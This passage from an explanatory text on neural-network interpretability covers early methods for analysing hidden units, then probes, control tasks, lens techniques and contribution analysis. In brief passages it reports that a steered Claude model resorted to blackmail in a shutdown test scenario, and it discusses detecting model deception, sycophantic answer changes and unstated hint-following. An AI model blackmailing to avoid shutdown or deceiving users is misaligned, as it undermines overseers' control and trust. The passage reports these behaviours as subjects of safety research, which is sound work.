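Wiles and Ollila were surprised to find that the network also had separate regions for scenes with no objects, one object and two objects, although no output unit had to represent the number. They suspected that 20 hidden units left room for information the task didn't require, so they trained another network with only eight. Its regions for the number of objects were no longer separate.

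### A test with random groups

Bullinaria's reading network had far more spare capacity. He used CDA to look for the direction that separates long "i" from short "i". As a check, he assigned the words to two groups at random and ran the analysis again.

With 160 words, CDA perfectly separated both the true groups and the random groups (B/S = 1.0000 for each). With every case of the two sounds in the training data (239 long and 272 short), B/S was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for the random ones, which now overlapped. Despite the high ratio for the true groups, their direction failed to classify new words and non-words properly, even when the network got them right.

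To determine the direction more precisely, Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words by combining 58 beginnings and 58 endings with the vowel spellings "i", "ia", "ie" and "y", with or without a final "e". B/S fell to 0.83, and about 43% of the items had scores in the range where both sounds occurred. Exceptions such as "give" and "pint" were again among the worst cases.

The overlap arises because CDA favours tight groups and the network's training mostly doesn't. A word that gives an output unit a total input of 5 produces an activation of 0.993, and one that gives it a total input of 20 produces an activation of practically 1, so training does almost nothing to bring the two words closer together. CDA chooses directions that bring such words together, even when this separates some borderline words less well.

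Bullinaria then tried to repair the direction. Each item has a score $D_\alpha = \sum_i V_i P_{i\alpha}$ along the direction $V$. Whenever an item fell on the wrong side, he nudged the direction by

$$\Delta V_i = \pm\varepsilon P_{i\alpha}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and the sign depends on whether the score should rise or fall. After enough nudges, the direction classified all 14,766 items correctly, with a B/S of 0.73. But items close to the boundary should have been the ones whose pronunciation the network was least sure of, and the match was very poor. The direction also pointed well away from the one that the network's own output weights define. Worse, the same procedure found a direction that perfectly separated the random groups in the training data, at a B/S of 0.49.

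The version with 30 hidden units gave better results. CDA alone gave overlapping groups at 0.75, and the nudges separated them at 0.69. No direction could separate the random groups any more.

### Why spare units make chance directions

About 270 of the reading network's 300 hidden units are spare. Their activations still differ from word to word, and according to Bullinaria, the procedure exploits this noise. With hundreds of irrelevant activations to combine, some weighted sum will fit almost any grouping.

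A standard result in geometry shows how serious this is. Suppose that $n$ points lie in $d$ dimensions with no special alignment, and that we divide them into two groups at random. A flat boundary can always separate the groups if $n$ is at most $d+1$, half the time if $n = 2(d+1)$, and almost never if $n$ is much larger. With 300 hidden units, the chance is 50% at 602 points. Bullinaria used only 511 training points, and the chance that a flat boundary can separate a random division of them is over 99.99%. With 30 hidden units, the chance is already down to 50% at 62 points, so a flat boundary could almost never separate a random division of 511.

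Chance also explains the ratio of 0.61. For two random groups, the best B/S that CDA can find averages $d/(n-1)$, or 1 if there are too few points for the formula. With 300 units and 511 points this is 0.59, so the 0.98 for the true groups should be compared with 0.59 rather than zero. The 0.83 on 14,766 items is stronger evidence, despite being lower, because the chance level there is only 0.02. By the same formula, a random division of Wiles and Ollila's 100 scenes would average 0.20 with 20 hidden units, so their regions are unlikely to be due to chance, even though they report no test with random groups.

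The four invented words are a weak demonstration for the same reason. A straight line can produce six of the seven ways to divide four points into two groups, so it is unsurprising that one direction groups "give" with the short vowels.

But chance cannot explain everything that went wrong. The repaired direction separated far too many items to be an accident, yet the items it placed near the border were not the ones that were borderline for the network. Many directions can separate two groups that have a gap between them, and the labels don't show which one the network uses.

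### Linear probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image recognition networks to predict what each picture showed (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers now also train linear probes on the activations of language models. These models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a list of activations for each token at each layer.

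Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They ran each statement through a model, recorded the activations $h$ at the final token of one layer, and subtracted the mean $\mu$ over the training statements. The probe then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true and $w$ is the direction to be learned. Training starts from some initial $w$ and repeatedly adjusts it to make the correct labels more probable. For a statement with label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), the adjustment is

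$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\,(y - p)(h - \mu)$$

This is almost the same as Bullinaria's repair, except that he moved the direction by a fixed amount for each misclassified item, while training the probe moves it by an amount that depends on how wrong the probe's answer was. Discriminant analysis is also still used. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared it with two other kinds of linear probe and chose the kind described here.

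The shortage of data is more extreme now than in 1994. Ying and colleagues worked mainly with a model that has 8192 activations per token, and they had about 1200 statements for most of the kinds of truth they studied. A flat boundary could in principle reproduce any labelling of so few points, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore meaningless, so researchers report accuracy on held-out examples, where a probe trained on random labels will do no better than chance.

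### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't always reveal memorization, because the same words appear in the training and held-out sets. A part-of-speech probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun and label it correctly in every new sentence, even if the network doesn't represent nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe could do by memorising labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

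On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this second probe could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

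Here the probe had more capacity than it needed, and the remedy was similar to Bullinaria's smaller network. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1000 units to 10, its accuracy on random labels fell to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real labels barely changed. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, did not reliably help.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. The score therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify individual words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than its first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because word identity is harder to read there.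 Selectivity is a good guide for choosing between probes on the same activations, but a less certain one for comparing layers or models.

Control tasks remain standard practice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. A good probe can pass such checks easily. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on networks that tracked whether a count was odd or even. Probes trained on the true labels reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while those trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

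### Information the network has but doesn't need

Even a selective probe may find a property that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any judgment. Probes could still distinguish past from present in these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as in networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

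Much of this information came from the word embeddings, pre-made lists of numbers representing each word. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues randomly inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings. A probe detected the irrelevant "c" with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, much as information about the number of objects weakened in Wiles and Ollila's network with eight hidden units.

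Finding out whether a network uses information requires tests that alter its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Removing components that only a truth probe relied on changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing components that the model's answer was also sensitive to changed up to 27%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects, where some activations affected the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

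A probe may also be detecting a proxy, a property that is only correlated with the label. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label, and that the failure of every probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the activations contain neither the property nor a close proxy. The best way to expose a proxy is to test the probe on data where the proxy doesn't match the label.

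### How well probes hold up on new data

In one clear case, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

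In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. A probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result, because a mismatch makes a negated statement true. By the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled both forms, so the early failure seems to reflect what the model has computed by that point. A researcher who tested only ordinary statements would have missed this failure.

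Ying and colleagues found a gap that persisted in the layer they chose as best for probing. Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement used to train them, and probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another's statements. But these probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt had asked for dishonesty so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but training on one kind of truth didn't find it. This is Bullinaria's problem again, since many directions fit the training examples but only some of them also fit other kinds of examples.

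*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, with over 2000 probes trained to predict which of a model's answers were unreliable. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking of the answers, and 0 means chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe with a small neural network scored 0.63 on the kind of data it was trained on. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training and test data differed more. The probability that the model gave to its own answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The losses were smaller, but still present, when another language model judged which answers were correct.

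Stacey and colleagues also trained new linear probes on each dataset, and these still worked. The activations therefore contained information about correctness but encoded it differently across datasets.

Some failures have more to do with the design of the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, where a large amount of ordinary code surrounded the request and diluted its effect on the average. A probe that took the highest score from any short stretch of text, also trained without long prompts, missed only 3.03% of the long attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

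Probes can keep working after some changes to the inputs or the model. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up which item goes with which. Without retraining, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. This held in all six models tested. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests still worked on later models derived from the one they were trained on, but they also flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

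### The price of choosing the labels

Labels let the analyst see when the method fails because a labelled direction, unlike a cluster tree, makes a prediction about every new word. A labelled direction can also pick out a distinction that accounts for very little of the variance, as long as there are enough examples to rule out chance.

Labelled examples reveal only the distinctions the analyst has already thought of. Wiles and Ollila discovered the regions for the number of objects because they happened to group the scenes by number, and their plots for color and shape gave them no reason to try it. Labels can also hide a difference. A probe for long and short vowels puts "find" in the same group as "gibe", so it cannot show whether the network treats vowels made long by a sub-rule differently from those made long by a final "e". Testing that would require separate labels for words that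 do and don't follow the general rule, and the analyst would have to know the rule before making them.

Linguists have listed the rules and exceptions for reading aloud, but nobody has such a list of the ways a language model might deceive someone. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most varied data available, and warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

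## Reading activations through the output weights

A labelled direction can separate long vowels from short ones even if the network doesn't use it. In a network with one hidden layer, the output weights define the direction the network uses, so there is no need to search for it.

### Projecting onto an output unit

To project a word onto an output unit, we multiply each hidden unit's activation by the weight of its connection to that output unit, add up the products, and subtract the output unit's threshold. For output unit $j$ and input $\alpha$,

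$$z_{j\alpha} = \sum_i W_{ij} P_{i\alpha} - \theta_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the output weight from hidden unit $i$ and $\theta_j$ is the threshold. The output unit computes this total anyway, just before it applies the sigmoid, so a positive projection means that the output is more on than off. The sigmoid never reverses the order of two totals, so ranking words by their projections gives the same order as ranking them by the network's actual outputs.

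Suppose the invented network with two hidden units has one output unit, which should be on for a long vowel. If its output weights are 1 and 10 and its threshold is 5.5, the projection is $z = h_1 + 10h_2 - 5.5$.

| Word | Vowel | Projection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| tint | short | -2.40 | 0.08 |
| lint | short | -2.85 | 0.05 |
| gibe | long | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| give | short | -0.62 | 0.35 |

"Give" is now on the correct side but visibly close to the boundary. If hidden unit 2 rose from 0.40 to 0.47, the network would pronounce the word to rhyme with "hive". Hidden unit 1, which put "give" next to "gibe" in the cluster tree, could not change the vowel even at its maximum of 1.

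CDA also put "give" with the short vowels, but between "lint" and "tint", as if it were a regular item. CDA's direction is only 14 degrees from the one the output weights define, and its B/S is higher (0.98 against 0.84). The higher ratio is misleading here because CDA gets it by moving "give" closer to the other short vowels, which hides how close the word is to the border.

Like CDA, the projection also avoids the problem of arbitrary scales.

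### The reading network's own directions

Bullinaria's reading network has 38 such directions, one for each phoneme. They are nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean angle of 84 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, so a plot of any two projections shows two largely separate facts about a word. Angles this large are not very surprising, since two random directions in a space with 300 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle.

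Bullinaria plotted the projections for long "i" against those for short "i". Each point has a positive projection for its own phoneme and a negative one for every other, so the two sounds occupy opposite quadrants. Words with neither sound would fall in the quadrant where both projections are negative. The network makes no errors, so all the exceptions are in the right quadrant. The points nearest the border between the two sounds tend to be exceptions such as "pint", homographs such as "wind" (one spelling with two pronunciations), and regular inconsistent words such as "hive", which follow the rule but resemble a word that breaks it.

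Some words lie close to an axis for other reasons. "Been" is borderline between short "i" and the vowel of "deed", and "sieve" has a very unusual spelling. A plot of short "i" against the consonant "f" shows a much wider gap, because hardly any spelling could represent either sound.

Along the diagonal from one "i" sound to the other, B/S is 0.72. Bullinaria's repaired CDA direction had almost the same ratio, 0.73, and also classified every item correctly, but it lay 63 degrees from the network's own direction. The original CDA direction lay 113 degrees away, or equivalently 67, because CDA doesn't fix which way along a line its direction points. In the version with 30 hidden units, the angles were only 24 degrees for CDA and 3 degrees after the repair. A search that uses labels can therefore separate the words perfectly and still be far from the direction the network uses when there are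 270 spare units, though it comes close when there are few.

### Learning to read, and the time it takes to name a word

The same plots can follow words through training. The weights start as small random numbers, so every hidden unit begins with an activation of about 0.5, and every word begins near the same point:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i W_{ij} - \theta_j$$

From there each word gradually moves towards its own quadrant, and similar words tend to follow similar paths. Frequent words get well inside the quadrant because the network trains on them more. Words with an ambiguous spelling are pulled towards two or more quadrants at once, and the strength of each pull depends on how common that pronunciation is. The network eventually uses the surrounding letters to choose the right pronunciation, but these words cross the border last and stay closest to it. Bullinaria warns against taking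 this picture too literally, because the output weights that define the axes also change during training.

He reports that this order of learning broadly agrees with a 1984 study of children by Backman and colleagues. If something interrupts the later stages, the words that suffer are the exceptions, which fits developmental surface dyslexia, a condition in which children have particular trouble with irregular words. (He also used the plots to follow words as he damaged a trained network.)

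Distance from the border can also be used to predict naming times, which are how long adults take to start reading a word aloud. In models where activity builds up gradually, the output for a phoneme grows at a rate proportional to its projection, so words near the border should take longer. Judging by the plots, frequent words should be faster overall, and regularity should make no difference among them. Among rare words, exceptions should be slowest, followed by regular inconsistent words, then regular words with no irregular neighbours. Strange spellings such as "sieve" should also cause delays.

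Bullinaria reports that these predictions broadly agree with experiments and that the network's simulated reaction times correlate well with several sets of human ones. This supports the idea that the projections reflect how hard a word is. It is weaker support for the network as a model of human reading, because any system that improves with practice and does worse on inconsistent spellings would probably put these groups of words in the same order.

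### Why the method doesn't carry over directly

The method is simple because the reading network has only one hidden layer and one output unit per phoneme. The hidden activations feed directly into the output units, and each phoneme has a single direction, given by the weights into its unit. If the network represented a phoneme as a pattern across several output units, no single set of weights would define "long i", and Bullinaria notes that the projections would be far less simple.

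Even where the projection works, it shows only what the output layer uses from the hidden units. It doesn't show how the network computed those activations, so, like a probe, it can't reveal whether the network produces the long vowel in "find" and "gibe" in different ways.

Language models satisfy one of the two conditions. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a matrix of output weights, called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every possible next token. So at the last layer, a language model can be read in the same way as the reading network. But there may be dozens of earlier layers, and the output weights don't apply to them directly.

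### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried applying the output weights to the earlier layers anyway. This method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, this treats all the layers in between as if they left the activations unchanged. That is clearly false, but it isn't absurd, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, list some of what researchers have found with lenses of this kind. Models refine their predictions gradually from layer to layer, for example, and multilingual models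 pass through an English-like stage before they produce a word in another language.

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where the model may store a concept along a different direction than in the final layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it also fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the changing directions by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix and adding a constant. Training adjusts the matrix and constant for each layer until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

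The tuned lens is similar to a probe whose labels are the model's own outputs. Like a probe, it has the weakness that it can use anything in the activations that is correlated with the answer. If an early layer's activations encode only that the answer will be a color, the tuned lens can already predict the most likely color.

### What the Jacobian lens computes

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained map with a measurement of cause and effect. Their question was how the final layer would change if an activation in an earlier layer changed very slightly. The answer is a Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of an activation at layer $\ell$ and an activation at the final layer. The slopes depend on the text, so the Jacobian lens uses their average:

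$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{s \ge t}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the position of the token whose activations change, $s$ is the same position or any later one, and the angle brackets stand for the average. The average runs over all such positions in 1000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens then computes

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

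and the result is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ play the same part as the output weights in the reading network, since each one is a direction at layer $\ell$ that belongs to one possible output. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, Gurnee and colleagues measured the slopes up to the second-to-last layer, because the last one sometimes added noise.)

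*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why slopes work better than a trained map. A trained map learns the model's usual end result when "basketball" is active in a middle layer, including everything that later layers work out from it. A slope measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so the lens stays closer to what the activations contain at that point. The review also argues that much of the gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. For example, after reading "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" long before it has reason to write the word.

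### Tests of the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that required an intermediate step, a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next word. In one prompt, the model had to identify a planet to give its color. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers, and the tuned lens ranked "red" first from early layers onward. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate steps best on all six sets, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two.

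It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token in most layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a good sign. They didn't design the lens to predict the output, and in their tests the directions that predicted it best were not the ones that best revealed the intermediate steps or had the largest effect on the answer. They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its added constant, which is the same for every input.

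The researchers altered the directions to check that the model uses them. In a swap, they measured how strongly two of the lens's directions were present in the activations and exchanged the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. On 50 prompts of this type, after the intermediate step was swapped, the model's first choice was the answer matching the new step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

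Such a swap might work only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap had an effect. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

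Another experiment suggests that part of an activation can strongly affect a model's answers while accounting for little of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept into a part that 16 of the lens's directions could rebuild, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the rebuilt part with another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

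They found a similar split in directions made from labelled examples. For each intermediate step, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the steps, much as a simple probe would. The part of this direction that the lens could rebuild made up about 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the rest from acting through the lens's directions in later layers. So a direction can be good at detecting a concept even if most of it has little to do with how the model uses that concept in these tasks.

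### What the lens misses

The model also uses information in ways that bypass the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the numbers for line length had no effect. When the model was asked how long the line was, the numbers appeared and swapping them changed its answer.

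Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which depends on the lens's directions, and automatic processing, which doesn't. They admit that they can't predict which kind a task will involve. If well-practised exceptions, such as irregular verb forms, count as automatic, the lens may miss them even though the model handles them correctly.

Averaging can hide exceptions too. Suppose that strengthening some activation raises the score of a word with a slope of 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it with a slope of -4 in the other half. The activation matters in every context, but its average slope is zero, so the lens would ignore it. Ostrow and colleagues made this precise by showing that the strength of the averaged Jacobian along a direction $v$ is a product of three factors,

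$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ is its consistency across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is its consistency across contexts. The two measures of consistency run from 0 to 1. A rule that works the same way everywhere scores highly on the last factor, while anything that reverses its effect in particular circumstances scores poorly. Ostrow and colleagues also proved that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share of the variance, large or small, which fits the small shares that Gurnee and colleagues measured.

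The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing to find or the lens cannot read them. *R-lens* provides evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. It describes a variant that calculates the slopes differently, to stop errors building up as the calculation works backwards through the layers. At the misspelled word "aganst", the variant ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never found it. At "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan, the variant found "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. The improvement was largest in large models and absent in the smallest ones. On nearly all the models tested, removing the variant's directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's, so the clearer words seem to reflect something the models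 use.

Another limit is the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black", a fragment the reader must recognise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore returned to discriminant analysis. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that broke off just before the word and calculated the direction that best distinguished these passages from the rest. This "template lens" found "blackmail". Using its directions to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" could also change a model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer without the intermediate steps.

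A list of words doesn't show how they fit together, either. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. In some places, the top words make no sense.

Independent tests have had mixed results. The outside review reports replicating several results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the average. It describes the lens as useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. A reader's comment on the review describes a test on a smaller Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while counting the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a gap too small to meet the standard set in advance.

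On the much older GPT-2 small, *J-Lens* found that the logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens at every layer. Much of that comparison measured how well each lens predicted the next token, which the Jacobian lens isn't designed to do. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, which is harder to explain away. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not apply to other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the standard Jacobian lens failed on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, until the researchers measured the slopes up to a different point in the computation.

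### Following the weights to the next feature

Researchers can also look at what a direction connects to next, rather than summarising all the later layers in one table of slopes. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a preliminary experiment of this kind by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner. They worked with features, which are directions that a second network has learned to pick out from a model's activity. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens the logit lens links to it, but features that look alike by these measures can have very different effects.

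When a model had to name the color of grass, for instance, two features related to "green" were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect on the answer. The difference was visible in their connections to later features. The first connected to features for naming colors, including one for producing the word "green". The second connected to features for writing colors as numerical codes in software, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the code for green.

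Goel, Kauvar and Turner then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer the model, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. They made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

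With only the example texts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens from the logit lens improved the score slightly, to 0.446. Adding the downstream features instead, ranked by connection strength and by how often the features were active together, gave 0.381, and using all three kinds of information gave 0.355. With ten groups the exact figures mean little, and even the best score is far from reliable. Still, the ranking makes sense for a deep network, where a feature in a middle layer affects the output mostly through later features rather than through its direct path to the output weights.

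Of several desperation-related features examined in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. In a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down, strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail instead of refusing. Strengthening any of the others did not.

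## Measuring what each unit contributes to an output

Contribution analysis multiplies each hidden unit's activation by its output weight and keeps the products separate, whereas an output weight projection adds them up. Two words can reach the same total through different hidden units, so the separate products may show a difference between "find" and "gibe" that can't be seen in the total.

### Activation times output weight

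Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989. For hidden unit $i$, output unit $j$ and input $\alpha$, he defined the contribution as

$$C_{ij\alpha} = (2t_{j\alpha} - 1)\, W_{ij} P_{i\alpha}$$

where $t_{j\alpha}$ is the target, the value the output unit should have. The first factor is +1 if the output should be on and -1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

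Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, repeat Sanger's reason for combining a unit's activation with its output weight. The unit has little effect on the output if either is small, even when the other is large. The four invented words illustrate this, with output weights of 1 and 10 and a threshold of 5.5. The table leaves out the sign factor for now.

| Word | Vowel | From hidden unit 1 | From hidden unit 2 | Threshold | Total |
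|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | short | 0.10 | 3.00 | -5.50 | -2.40 |
| lint | short | 0.15 | 2.50 | -5.50 | -2.85 |
| gibe | long | 0.90 | 7.00 | -5.50 | 2.40 |
| give | short | 0.88 | 4.00 | -5.50 | -0.62 |

For "give", hidden unit 1 is more than twice as active as hidden unit 2 but contributes less than a quarter as much. Hidden unit 2 accounts for 3.00 of the 3.02 difference between the totals for "give" and "gibe".

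The sign factor reverses the signs of the entries for the three words with short vowels. For "give" the contributions become -0.88 and -4.00, so both hidden units push the output toward a long vowel, and only the threshold keeps it short.

Cluster analysis can also use contributions instead of activations as each word's coordinates. "Give" is then 1.27 from "tint", 1.67 from "lint" and 3.00 from "gibe", so the analysis that misplaced it would now group it with the other short-vowel words. Shrinking a unit's activations and enlarging its output weights to match doesn't change these distances, because the products stay the same. The result may not be as clear in a larger network, because contributions that cancel each other out in the total still add to the distance between two words.

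### Slices of a three-dimensional array

A full set of contributions is a three-dimensional array with one number for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. For Bullinaria's reading network, the array has about 290 million numbers. Sanger handled the size of such arrays by taking two-dimensional slices and applying PCA to each one.

He tried this on a small version of NETtalk. A slice for a single output unit shows which hidden units contribute to it, and a slice for a single hidden unit shows which outputs it influences and for which inputs. The two can give quite different impressions of the same network, since an output may depend on many hidden units while each has a fairly narrow role.

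Bullinaria recommends using such slices with any of the methods usually applied to activations, though he doesn't report trying this on the reading network. He also changes the sign factor, so that it depends on whether the network's own output is on or off and not on the target. The two versions agree whenever the network is right. (Bullinaria also compares single contributions with the total to judge how fragile a network is.)

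### Networks with connections that skip layers

In the reading network, everything that reaches the output passes through the hidden layer. This isn't true of the networks Shultz and Elman studied, which they trained with cascade-correlation, a procedure that begins with no hidden units and adds them one at a time. Each new unit is the candidate whose activations correlate best with the network's remaining error. It forms its own layer, receives connections from all the inputs and earlier hidden units, and connects directly to the output.

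The inputs also keep their direct connections to the output, and these connections do much of the computation. Three of Shultz and Elman's networks learned to add two numbers and report whether the sum was greater than, less than or equal to a third. The hidden unit mainly distinguished "equal" from "unequal". It didn't need to do the addition, because the output units already add up whatever reaches them, so the hidden activations were the wrong place to look for the sum.

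Shultz and Elman therefore also counted the inputs as sending units, and calculated a contribution for every weight leading into an output unit. They replaced Sanger's three-dimensional array with a table of one row per output weight and one column per input pattern. (Their targets were -0.5 and 0.5, so the sign factor was $2t$.) They then applied PCA to the table and rotated the main components so that each depended strongly on only a few contributions.

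### Three choices and their effects

Like Sanger, Shultz and Elman gave each contribution a sign based on the target output, and they used the correlations between contributions rather than the covariances. Their results made them doubt this use of the target. A network has no access to the target when it produces an answer, so a description of its knowledge arguably shouldn't include the target. But without these signs, the table doesn't show which contributions help and which hinder.

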